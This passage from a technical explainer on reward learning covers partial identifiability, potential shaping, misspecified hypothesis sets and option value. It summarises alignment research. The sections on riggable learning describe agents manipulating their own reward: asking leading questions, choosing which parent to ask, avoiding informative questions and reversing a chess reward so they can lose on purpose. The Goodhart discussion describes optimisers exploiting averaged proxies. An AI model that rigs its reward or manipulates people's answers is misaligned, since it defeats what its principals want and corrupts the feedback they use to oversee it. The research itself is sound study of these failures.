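Under A, the principal wants the robot to spend time at the bench. Under B, they want it to reach the bench, but they dislike each further step it spends there and dislike its leaving even more. The best policy under both is to go to the bench and stay, which from the dock earns 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9 under A and 18 − 9 = 9 under B.

A demonstrator's mistakes don't help the robot tell A from B. Waiting one step at the dock loses 0.9 under both hypotheses, and leaving the bench and coming straight back loses 1.9 under both. If mistakes that lose more reward are rarer, the demonstrator makes each mistake equally often under A and B, so the robot could watch forever without learning which is right.

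B differs from A by *potential shaping*, a change to reward functions that Andrew Ng and co-authors described in 1999. It gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$ and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole trajectory, nearly all the added terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = -\Phi(s_0).$$

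Every trajectory from the same starting state therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the ranking of policies doesn't change. In the example, $\Phi$ is 20 at the bench and 0 at the dock. Any other number at the bench would lead to the same behaviour, so A and B are two members of an infinite family.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) shows which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of data the same. It treats a data source as a function $f$ that turns a reward function into data. If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, no amount of that data can distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$.

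Potential shaping is one such change. Another is *redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also leaves some kinds of data unchanged, as does changing the reward for something that never happens in the environment, such as crossing lava on Alice's lava-free maps.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward function that leave the data the same | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
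|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations that include every best action in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best | Yes |
| Noisily rational demonstrations | Potential shaping, redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every starting state, changes to moves the agent can never reach | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible moves | Yes |
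| Error-free comparisons of clips of any length | Changes to impossible moves, positive scaling and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order of rewards and keep zero at zero | Not always |

The last column concerns *ambiguity tolerance*. A task tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result. Written with a function $h$ that turns a reward function into the result the agent needs, such as the set of best policies, the condition is

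$$f(r_1) = f(r_2) \;\Rightarrow\; h(r_1) = h(r_2).$$

The robot doesn't need to choose between A and B as long as its only job is to go to the bench and stay there.

Comparisons of short clips could separate A from B, because one step at the bench is worth more than one step at the dock under A but less under B. The person comparing them would have to judge only what happens in each clip and ignore what it leads to. Regan and Boutilier warned that people may fail to do this.

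Noisy comparisons can reveal more than error-free ones. Suppose a one-step task has three outcomes, worth either 0, 6 and 10 or 0, 4 and 10. Someone who never makes a mistake ranks the outcomes the same way in both cases. But an action with an even chance of the best and worst outcomes is worth 5, so the agent should prefer it to the middle outcome only in the second case. In the Bradley–Terry model, how often someone chooses the worse of two outcomes reveals how far apart their values are. Skalse and colleagues stress that this inference depends heavily on people's mistakes following the assumed pattern.

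An agent that hedges may need to know more than which policy is best. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that optimal demonstrations generally don't determine how the other policies rank, except in the very smallest environments. For example, a user who always writes short summaries shows that they like summaries best, but the combined report could be their second choice or their last. This doesn't matter if the agent can write the summary, but if it has to compromise between several users, it needs to know how much each of them would lose. Noisily rational demonstrations do determine the whole ranking, provided the agent has the right model of the noise.

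### When the environment changes

Suppose the principal now wants the robot to plan further ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99. Going to the bench and staying there earns 99 under A. Under B it earns 18 − 99 = −81, so the robot should never leave the dock. Whether A or B is true made no difference to the original task, but it now determines what the robot should do, and more demonstrations at the old discount factor cannot help the robot decide.

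If A and B are the only candidates, the robot can hedge by going to the bench, staying for 78 steps and then returning to the dock for good. This policy has a regret of about 45 under both hypotheses. Going and never returning would have a regret of 81 under B, and never going would have a regret of 99 under A.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. With $\Phi = 100$ at the bench, moving the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.91 makes staying at the dock the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if shaping leaves the data unchanged, the data aren't enough to identify the best policy under any other discount factor, however close, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

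They prove a similar result for redistribution when the transition probabilities change, and illustrate it with a slippery grid. A robot that tries to move right lands either directly to the right or on one of the two diagonal cells on that side, each equally likely. Suppose reward function C gives 3 for landing directly to the right and 0 for the diagonals, while D gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both reverse the signs for moves to the left and give 0 for landing directly above or below. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both, since 3/3 = 1 and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands where it aims, C rewards moving right and D rewards moving left.

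These worst-case results don't show that a learned reward function will usually fail after a small change. A limit on the size of rewards would rule out the most extreme cases of shaping. Redistribution requires rewards that depend on where an action leads, so C and D are impossible if the designer knows that the reward depends only on the current state and the action.

Skalse and colleagues show that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each separates some reward functions that the other can't. They suggest collecting data in several environments, because most of the common sources leave similar ambiguities when they come from the same one. For example, watching a person on a dry floor as well as a slippery one would separate C from D, while a thousand more demonstrations on the slippery floor would not.

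### Separating preferences from irrationality

The results so far assume that the agent knows how people turn their preferences into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. The agent knows the person's policy $\pi$ in every situation and tries to find the pair $(p, R)$ that produced it, where $p(R) = \pi$.

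Every reward function $R$ fits the observed policy $\pi$, because some planner ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. Take a user who always asks for a short summary. They may want a summary and ask for what they want. They may want a long report and always ask for the opposite of what they want. Or they may ask for summaries out of habit and have no preferences at all. Asking "is that really what you want?" doesn't help, because the answer is more behaviour, and each explanation can include a planner that answers yes.

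Hedging offers limited protection when every reward function remains possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and co-authors, which implies that for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have. Tossing a coin between the short summary and the long report already reaches this limit, since it cuts the largest regret from 20 to 10.

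Preferring simple explanations gives little reason to reject empty ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Each explanation pairs a planner $p$ with a reward $R$, and if the pair fits the behaviour, applying $p$ to $R$ produces the policy $\pi$. A few more lines of code turn that policy into an empty explanation, such as a planner that always follows $\pi$ combined with a reward of zero for everything, or a reward of 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The programs for these empty explanations are therefore never much longer than the program for the simplest explanation that fits.

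If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as a penalty and every penalty as a reward. The two pairs are about equally complex, but an agent that acted on the second would work against everything the person wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the explanation people would consider sensible is much more complex than the empty ones. It has to specify how far each act is a mistake, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. They present this as a conjecture, and the argument has a gap. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest program that reproduces it might work by computing what a person wants and then how they go wrong. Then the sensible explanation would be nearly as short as the empty ones. But so would the reversed explanation, so simplicity would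 still give only a weak reason to reject it, and that reason would depend on the programming language.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this problem with one in physics. If a theory says that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts, no evidence can favour either theory over the other. This is harmless because a physicist could use either one to make predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also be impossible to tell apart, but lead to very different outcomes when an AI system maximises them. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee and avoids heroin. The coffee habit might be a mistake that a good assistant would help them break, or the mistake might be avoiding heroin, since they would behave as if they wanted it once they had tried it.

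### Assumptions and other kinds of evidence

People often agree when they judge someone else's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that observation alone can't establish. An agent can therefore still learn preferences despite the result, but a designer has to supply some of these assumptions. Even a weak assumption can help a lot. If the agent assumes that people usually ask for what they want, it can rule out the hypothesis that the user always asks for the opposite.

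Assuming that people are noisily rational narrows the possibilities further but ignores systematic biases. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases from data instead. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues learned the model of behaviour and the reward function in separate steps, and concluded that this approach faces significant practical challenges.

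A designer could also label some examples of biases and preferences and let the agent generalise. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes two ways this might turn out. In the optimistic case, a few labels teach the agent roughly what a preference is, and it can then learn much more from psychology papers, novels and other writing. In the pessimistic case, some biases resemble preferences more than they resemble other biases, and the agent makes large errors wherever it has no labels. The extra reading doesn't help, because its writers assume readers who already understand people. An agent without that understanding learns only that a human wrote those words. Armstrong argues that greater intelligence wouldn't solve this, because the agent lacks information about where to draw the line between biases and preferences.

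In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests a second source of evidence, the difference between what people do and what they approve of. For example, people tend to favour the present more in their actions than in their stated preferences. If the underlying preference is the same, the difference must come from a bias in one of the two. The agent still has to assume which one to trust, and Martin expects that it would also need some labels, though perhaps fewer. This method also fails for any bias that affects actions and approval equally.

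Looking at how a person reaches a decision might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls, which ends the hand and pays the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is even stronger. The two reward functions are exact opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Her decision procedure could distinguish them, because in the first case she calls when the cards suggest a chance of winning above one half, and in the second she calls when her opponent's behaviour suggests a chance below one half.

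Reading a procedure this way requires knowing what its parts represent. A variable called "chance of winning" in a program might not measure that, and a brain has no labels. Watching the player in other games might be easier, but any conclusion about her wishes would still depend on assumptions about how she plays.

A person's bias can help an agent learn their reward function if the agent knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so their behaviour doesn't show which is larger. An overly optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An agent that knows about the optimism can therefore learn more from this person than from the rational one. An agent with the wrong model of the person could instead become confident in the wrong reward function.

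### Measuring the loss that remains

Ambiguity tolerance is a yes-or-no test. A task fails it even if choosing the wrong hypothesis would make almost no difference. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how much difference it could make. They define a loss $L(r, x)$ for producing output $x$ when $r$ is the intended reward. The agent chooses the output whose largest loss across the feasible set $\mathcal{R}$ is smallest:

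$$x^* \in \arg\min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x), \qquad I = \min_x \max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} L(r,x).$$

They call $I$ the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. If the output is a policy and the loss is regret, $x^*$ is the minimax-regret policy and $I$ is the minimax regret. In the original report example, $I$ is 4.

The uninformativeness of the same evidence can vary by task. Unlimited demonstrations at a discount factor of 0.9 have an uninformativeness of zero if the robot will plan with the same factor, because the same policy is optimal under A and B. If the robot will plan with a factor of 0.99, the possible loss is large.

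In a small simulation, Lazzati and Metelli put three kinds of object on a three-lane road. A simulated person valued a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2, but the agent didn't know these values. It had to estimate how much more the person would value always steering right than always steering left. The correct answer was 0.39. The agent had six pieces of feedback, a mix of demonstrations and comparisons, and the reward functions that fitted them allowed any answer from −0.62 to 1.02.

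The robust answer is 0.2, the midpoint of this range. Its error can't exceed 0.82, the distance to either end, and any other answer would be farther from one end. An agent that picked an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set might have answered 1.02 when the truth was −0.62, an error of about 1.64. For this type of task, the midpoint always halves the largest possible error. Its actual error in this case was 0.19, but the simulation was an illustration and doesn't show how the method performs on average.

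The range includes zero, so the feedback didn't establish which policy the person preferred. If the agent had to pick one, it could lose at most 0.62 by steering right and 1.02 by steering left, so it should steer right. A designer might still reasonably consider a possible loss of 0.62 too large.

When the task is to output a reward function, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. For example, if a reward must be either 0 or 1, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.5, which is certainly wrong. The combined report is a similar compromise. Most reward-learning methods pick a function from the feasible set and treat it as the intended reward, without estimating the possible loss.

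The guarantee holds only if the feasible set contains the intended reward and the reward functions in it share a scale. Lazzati and Metelli limit every reward to between 0 and 1. Without some limit, potential shaping could make the loss at a new discount factor arbitrarily large. The calculation can also be difficult. Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, efficiently estimates how strongly someone prefers one policy to another, but they don't offer a single method for every task.

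Before collecting data, a developer could ask what worst-case loss would remain with unlimited data of the planned kind. If that loss is acceptable, the agent can gather evidence until its current worst-case loss is acceptable too, then hedge across the remaining hypotheses. If it isn't, no amount of that data can make the worst case acceptable, so the developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as comparisons of short clips or demonstrations in another environment, or an extra assumption about people that the developer is prepared to defend.

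If neither is available, Lazzati and Metelli say that one has to accept a guarantee weaker than a worst-case one. A developer could, for example, use a prior to estimate the average loss. This may be reasonable when mistakes are small and easy to undo, but more data of the same kind will never correct the prior's odds between hypotheses that predict the same data. When the possible loss is severe, it is safer not to deploy the agent for that task. The agent may still be useful for tasks that tolerate the ambiguity, just as the robot is useful if it keeps to the original discount factor.

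## When the answers point to the wrong reward

When the evidence fits several reward functions, an agent with the right assumptions at least knows that it is unsure, but one with wrong assumptions can ask sensible questions, get honest answers, apply Bayes' rule correctly and still become certain of the wrong reward function. This can happen because the intended reward is missing from its hypotheses, because it misreads how people express their wishes, or because its own actions shape what it learns.

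### A hypothesis set without the intended reward

Suppose H1 and H2 are both false in the report example. The user has to pass the document to an auditor and wants brief text with every source listed, a possibility the agent has never considered. Under this reward function, the combined report scores 8, the long report scores 4, and the short summary scores −10 because it leaves out the sources.

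The agent shows the user 20 sections from old reports and asks whether each should be shorter or longer. It expects a user who wants a summary (H1) to say "shorter" 90% of the time, and a user who wants a full report (H2) to say it 10% of the time. The real user says "shorter" for the 11 sections that are wordy and "longer" for the 9 that lack sources. Each "shorter" multiplies the odds of H1 against H2 by 9, and each "longer" divides them by 9. The odds move from 1 to $9^{11-9} = 81$, so the agent is 98.8% sure of H1 and writes the short summary. If it hadn't asked, it would have written the combined report. Asking carried no penalty and the user answered honestly, but the agent's true score was 18 points lower than if it hadn't asked.

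More questions make the agent surer. If the user goes on saying "shorter" 55% of the time, the odds after 100 answers are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion to one. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) cites the general result, which Berk published in 1966. Under mild conditions, a posterior that lacks the true hypothesis concentrates on those whose predictions come closest to the real source of the data, as measured by KL divergence. If the user says "shorter" with probability $q$ and a hypothesis predicts probability $p$, the divergence is

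$$q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $q = 0.55$, this is 0.41 for H1 and 0.63 for H2, so the answers favor H1. H1 predicts the answers better than H2 does, but its recommendation is worse, because it recommends the short summary, which is the worst of the three documents for this user.

The combined report happened to suit the auditor, but hedging doesn't guarantee that. If the user had to send the document to an office that rejects anything with a summary attached, the combined report might score −20. Its largest regret of 4 is the maximum over H1 and H2 only, so its regret could be larger under a reward function outside that set.

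### Whether Bayesian uncertainty beats Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises for it. Armstrong argued that an agent could escape this problem by keeping a probability distribution over many reward functions instead of trusting one proxy. Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, disagreed, reasoning that if a slightly wrong reward function is dangerous to optimise, an average of such functions is too, because it is also slightly wrong. The average may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but Demski saw no reason to expect it to hold up indefinitely. The mean-reward result shows that an agent that can learn nothing more is optimising exactly such an average.

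Part of the objection concerns *realizability*, the assumption that one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning depend on it. Demski thinks the assumption is unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of a world far more complicated than any distribution it can write down. Without realizability, the agent's beliefs may never converge.

Including the intended reward among the hypotheses isn't enough either. Suppose ten reward hypotheses are equally likely and each scores plans from 0 to 10. Plan A scores 8 under all ten. Plan B scores 10 under nine of them and 0 under the true one. An agent that maximises expected reward picks B, which averages 9. When all hypotheses use the same range, this agent is sure to avoid the worst possible outcome under a given hypothesis only if that hypothesis has a probability above 1/2. Maximin and minimax regret would both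 pick A, so they guard against bad outcomes even under an improbable hypothesis, provided it is in the set.

Demski called the one-half figure a first-pass analysis, and replies to the post gave reasons to expect a better result. Hypotheses that fit the same evidence usually agree about a lot, so a plan that is excellent for nine of them is rarely terrible for the tenth. Armstrong replied that the figure applies only if the intended reward is roughly linear in resources. If the reward falls steeply when something essential disappears, that loss greatly lowers the average, so the agent will avoid it. David Manheim considered an agent that gives equal weight to endorphins and to some better account of happiness. Real happiness also produces endorphins, so pursuing it scores well on both measures, while drugging everyone scores well only on endorphins.

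Another commenter expected questions to solve the problem. If a plan scores very badly under even one plausible hypothesis, asking about it is valuable, so the agent will ask before acting. Demski answered that the agent will eventually be unable to get evidence that separates the remaining hypotheses, and will then optimise their average as hard as it can. The hypotheses give similar scores to familiar plans, because they were all fitted to feedback on such plans, but different scores to strange ones. A powerful search will tend to find a strange plan that scores extremely high under most hypotheses, and those scores will outweigh the low scores under the few others. As one alternative, Demski mentioned raising each score to the power of its hypothesis's probability and multiplying the results. Plan B would then score zero, as it would under Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of 0.

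Armstrong returned to the question in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* and defended averaging against worst-case rules. If exactly one of $10^{24}$ variables is essential and nobody knows which, an agent that maximises its worst score treats all of them as essential. If one has already been lost, the agent will give up nearly everything else for a minute chance of getting it back. Armstrong adds that any good reason for a worst-case rule is also information about the reward, which a designer could build into the average. But he concedes that averaging fails when a key variable is missing from every hypothesis. An agent whose hypotheses include only economic output and human survival will never protect happiness, whatever probabilities it assigns.

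Worst-case rules have the same weakness. One comment on Demski's post gives a condition under which a hedge would be safe even if the set of hypotheses didn't include the intended reward. For every plan the intended reward would rule out, the set must contain at least one hypothesis that also rules it out. The condition helps only if the agent follows a rule that lets a single hypothesis block a plan, which maximizing expected reward doesn't do, and it seems hard to check in advance.

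In *AISC team report* (2023), participants in the research programme AI Safety Camp accept that maximising expected reward would be best for an agent with ideal beliefs, but doubt that any real agent could have them. Priors are hard to specify, and exact updating takes too much computation. The actions that look best are also usually far from the situations for which designers have data, so the prior matters most where nobody has tested it.

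### Sources that contradict each other

A wrong model of the person can lead the agent away from the intended reward even when that reward is among its hypotheses. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model can produce large errors in the inferred reward. But in the paper's experiments, which covered several biases and environments, the reward error fell steadily as the assumed model came closer to how people behaved.

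An agent can detect such an error when two sources of evidence disagree. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may say "toast" to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. A method that learns from her words will be confident that she wants toast, and one that learns from her choices will be confident that she wants cake, so at least one of them is wrong.

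Bayes' rule multiplies the two likelihoods, which can give absurd results. Suppose each method gives 99% to its favourite, 0.999% to pasta and 0.001% to the other method's favourite. From an even prior, the product makes pasta about 83% likely, although neither source suggested that Alice wants it. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want the agent to retreat to a wider distribution instead. They list four properties that such a distribution should have:

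- It includes every reward function that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, in case each source is wrong about different things.
- It includes intermediate trade-offs. If one source says that Alice cares about short flights and the other that she cares about cheap ones, a flight of middling price and length should remain a candidate.
- Where both sources lead to the same behaviour, the reward functions in the distribution should lead to it too.
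- Behaviour that follows one source is about as probable as behaviour that follows the other.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes behaviour instead of reward weights. It draws a random share $b$ and simulates a set of paths. A share $b$ of the paths comes from an agent optimising the first source's reward function, and the rest come from an agent optimising the second's. MIRD then finds the single reward function that best explains the whole set, and repeats the process with new values of $b$. Mixing behaviour prevents a source from dominating simply because its rewards are larger numbers.

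Each resulting reward function leads, on average, to a blend of the two original behaviours. If the original behaviours are worth $V_1$ and $V_2$ under the intended reward, the blend is worth $\alpha V_1 + (1-\alpha)V_2$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which is at least the smaller of $V_1$ and $V_2$. Assuming the same noisily rational planner throughout, following any reward function in the distribution is therefore never worse than following the worse source, though this guarantees little if both sources are bad.

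A variant called MIRD-IF starts from every combination of individual weights, which covers more possible errors but loses the guarantee. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the methods in a small simulated kitchen, where the agent could turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast, but couldn't reverse any step. The agent's planner avoided steps that would leave it unable to serve other reward functions in the distribution.

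In one test, the first source gave 3 to cake, 0 to toast and 1 to pasta, and the second swapped the values for cake and toast. With MIRD the agent made dough, which is progress towards either cake or toast but rules out pasta. With MIRD-IF it left the flour alone, because combining the first source's zero for toast with the second's zero for cake gives a reward function that values only pasta. Leaving the flour is the right choice if each source overrates its favourite, but making dough is better if one of them is correct. No method can handle both cases well, since a distribution that allows for more errors gives the agent less information about what to do.

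An even wider distribution can stop the agent from doing things that both sources support. The researchers also tried treating each source as the truth plus normally distributed noise. When both sources favoured cake, this method still left a probability of more than a fifth that Alice disliked it, and the agent didn't bake. The agent baked a cake under all the other methods.

In another test, one source valued only toast, with a reward of 1, and the other valued only cake, with a reward between 0.01 and 0.7. Adding the two rewards always led the agent to make toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the most likely to keep both options open by making dough, though sometimes the agent did nothing. These were toy experiments with five random seeds. They didn't test how well the distributions work as a starting point for asking questions, which was one of the method's main purposes.

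### Learning that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward while acting on it may have a reason to influence the answers it gets. Armstrong (2015) raised this problem in *Motivated Value Selection* for agents that update their values as they act. For example, if an assistant finds summaries easy to write well and treats whatever the user says as correct, it can expect the most reward from asking a leading question such as "A short summary is fine, isn't it?"

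*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts that parent's answer as their reward function. Succeeding as a banker is worth 10 under the banker reward function, and succeeding as a doctor is worth 1 under the doctor reward function. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing whom to ask.

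They define a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function $r_i$ a probability $P(r_i \mid h)$ after a history $h$ of actions and observations. The process is *unriggable* if the expected reward function,

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\sum_i P(r_i \mid h)\,r_i,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and stays so from any point in the history onwards. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Good's theorem needs the probabilities after an answer to average out to those before it, but in a riggable process the agent can choose what they average out to.

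A process is *uninfluenceable* if learning about the reward consists entirely of learning facts about the environment $\mu$:

$$P(r_i \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(r_i \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h).$$

In an uninfluenceable process, $P(r_i \mid \mu)$ doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still manipulate some unriggable processes. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded for losing. Whether or not it does this, each reward function has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

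Armstrong and colleagues built the career example as a small grid, with the father one step from the start and the mother two steps away. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They counted the mother's answer as correct, and compared an ordinary agent with one whose reward depended only on what the mother would say, whether or not the agent asked her.

| What the parents would say | Learning process | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate | True score | Score of the other agent |
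|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each parent equally likely to say either | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, equally likely to be either | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

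In the first row, the agent already knows what the mother will say, but it walks over to hear it because only the spoken answer changes its reward. This wastes 0.4 under both reward functions. In the second row, it avoids a question whose answer it can predict, because the money still counts for half as long as it doesn't ask. The agent stays uncertain because that gets it more reward, though from the outside this could look like sensible hedging.

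The remedy is to define the reward by what would have happened without the agent's influence. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. It can write that function itself. If the instruction instead refers to what a person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. But the designer has to specify that hypothetical case precisely, including what counts as "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues also warn that any process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, which is a problem because designers often want to correct the process as it runs.

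An agent could check for rigging before it asks a question by predicting how each wording would change its beliefs on average. If a leading question and a neutral one give different averages, the agent's rule for interpreting answers is wrong. The check needs a good model of how people respond to leading questions, so it will miss influences the agent doesn't understand.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

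A posterior only compares hypotheses with each other, so it can assign a high probability to one even when all of them predict badly. The agent in the auditor case could have noticed that its hypotheses predicted badly. A user who wanted a summary would say "shorter" 11 or fewer times out of 20 in only about one of every 17,000 sets of 20 answers, and H2 fits the answers even less well.

The agent can use this signal by estimating how reliable the answers are. If it treats the user's reliability as unknown, anywhere between 50% and 100%, the same 20 answers raise H1 to only 67%, and it still writes the combined report. But with 55 "shorter" answers out of 100, H1 would reach about 84% and the agent would stop hedging. So it also has to react to the low reliability itself, because a cooperative user whose answers look barely better than chance is probably answering a question the agent hasn't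 understood.

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) developed this idea for robot arms. As in inverse reward design, the robot assumes that a choice becomes exponentially more likely as its reward rises. Here the choice is a demonstrated path. The person's weights for the path's features are $\theta$, and $\beta$ measures how closely the person's behaviour follows $\theta$. Most methods fix $\beta$, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with $\theta$ and call it *situational confidence*. If $\beta$ is low for every $\theta$, none of the robot's hypotheses explains what the person did.

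Twelve people guided a robot arm holding a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right hypothesis. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no feature for, confidence was uniformly low. But a missing feature doesn't lower confidence when a known feature changes along with it. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the laptop mattered.

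False alarms also occur. People found it hard to demonstrate "stay close to the table" as the robot defined it, so single demonstrations looked noisy even though the feature was in the set. Combining all 12 demonstrations fixed this. Bobu and colleagues expect missed alarms to become more common as hypothesis sets get richer, because some hypothesis will then fit almost any single input. Detecting the error would take far more input, with greater variety.

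A robot can learn something false from corrections that its hypotheses can't explain. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a person pushes a robot arm away from her body, and the robot, which has no concept of distance to people, learns to move closer to the table. Bobu and colleagues later had 12 participants correct a robot by hand. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating $\beta$ (how well its hypotheses explain the corrections) led to significantly lower regret than fixing it. The robot still didn't learn what the participants wanted, but it didn't get worse at what it already did correctly. The two methods did equally well when the robot had the feature.

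After an alarm, a robot can ignore the input or stop and ask for clarification. In the report example, asking about length again wouldn't help, but asking "what is the document for?" could reveal the auditor. If the agent can't ask, it should compare the hedge with the resolved choice while allowing for a missing hypothesis. Suppose it gives probability $m$ to a reward function like the auditor's and divides the rest between H1 and H2 at 81 to 1. The short summary then has an expected score of about $9.76 - 19.76m$, and the combined report $6 + 2m$, so the hedge is better when $m$ is above roughly 17%. The agent can't do this calculation for a reward function nobody has imagined. However, a designer could use earlier projects to estimate how often the hypotheses left out something important, and how well compromises did in those cases.

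Sometimes only part of the evidence is bad. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use statistical patterns in the demonstrations to work out which features a person taught well and which they neglected, while a language model picks out irrelevant ones. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, returns to a flat prior on the neglected ones, and assumes that the irrelevant ones hardly matter. It then asks the person to choose between pairs of paths. The standard method starts from everything the demonstrations seemed to show, so it had to use its early questions to undo false confidence. In simulation, the new method beat it by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

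The robot can also tell people which neglected feature to concentrate on. In a study with 12 participants, both the new prior and these explanations improved what the robot learned, though the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis in every condition. In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first and then made results worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. A wrong diagnosis also makes the prior wrong. If the robot mistakes a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discards good evidence and needs new answers to replace it. The robot also chooses from a list of candidate features, so a concern that isn't on the list will stay missing however good the questions are.

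## Deferring to a person and keeping options open

A correction helps only if it comes before the damage is permanent. An agent that doubts its hypotheses can therefore begin with steps it can undo and decide the rest when it knows more. It can also give its principal a veto by announcing its plan and waiting before it acts. Both approaches postpone part of the decision, so they differ from hedging permanently and from asking immediately.

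### Option value

Suppose the work in the original report example takes two days. A question would lower the score by 5 on the first day, when the user is busy, but by only 1 on the second. The agent could send the combined report to the printer on the first day and score 6. It could ask immediately and score 10 − 5 = 5. Or it could spend the first day drafting material that both documents need, ask on the second day, and finish the right one. If the delay lowers the score by 2, this plan scores 10 − 2 − 1 = 7.

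The draft would be a bad plan without the answer. The agent could still turn it into a combined report, but a late combined report scores only 4. *Option value* is the expected gain from being able to choose after more evidence arrives. If a first act $a$ leaves the policies $\Pi(a)$ available, and $y$ is the evidence that arrives before the next step, the option value of $a$ is

$$\text{OV}(a) = \sum_y P(y)\max_{\pi\in\Pi(a)}\mathbb{E}[V_r(\pi)\mid y] \;-\; \max_{\pi\in\Pi(a)}\mathbb{E}[V_r(\pi)].$$

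The draft has an option value of 8 − 4 = 4, from which the agent must subtract 1 for asking the question. Printing the combined report has an option value of zero, because it leaves the agent no further choices. The formula is the same as the one for the value of information, except that the agent's first action now determines which policies it can still follow.

Being able to undo an act has no value by this measure if no useful evidence will arrive. If the user replies on the second day with probability $s$, and an unanswered question still lowers the score by 1, the draft is worth $7s + 3(1-s)$, which is more than 6 only when $s$ is above 3/4. Otherwise the agent should print the combined report on the first day.

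### The off-switch game

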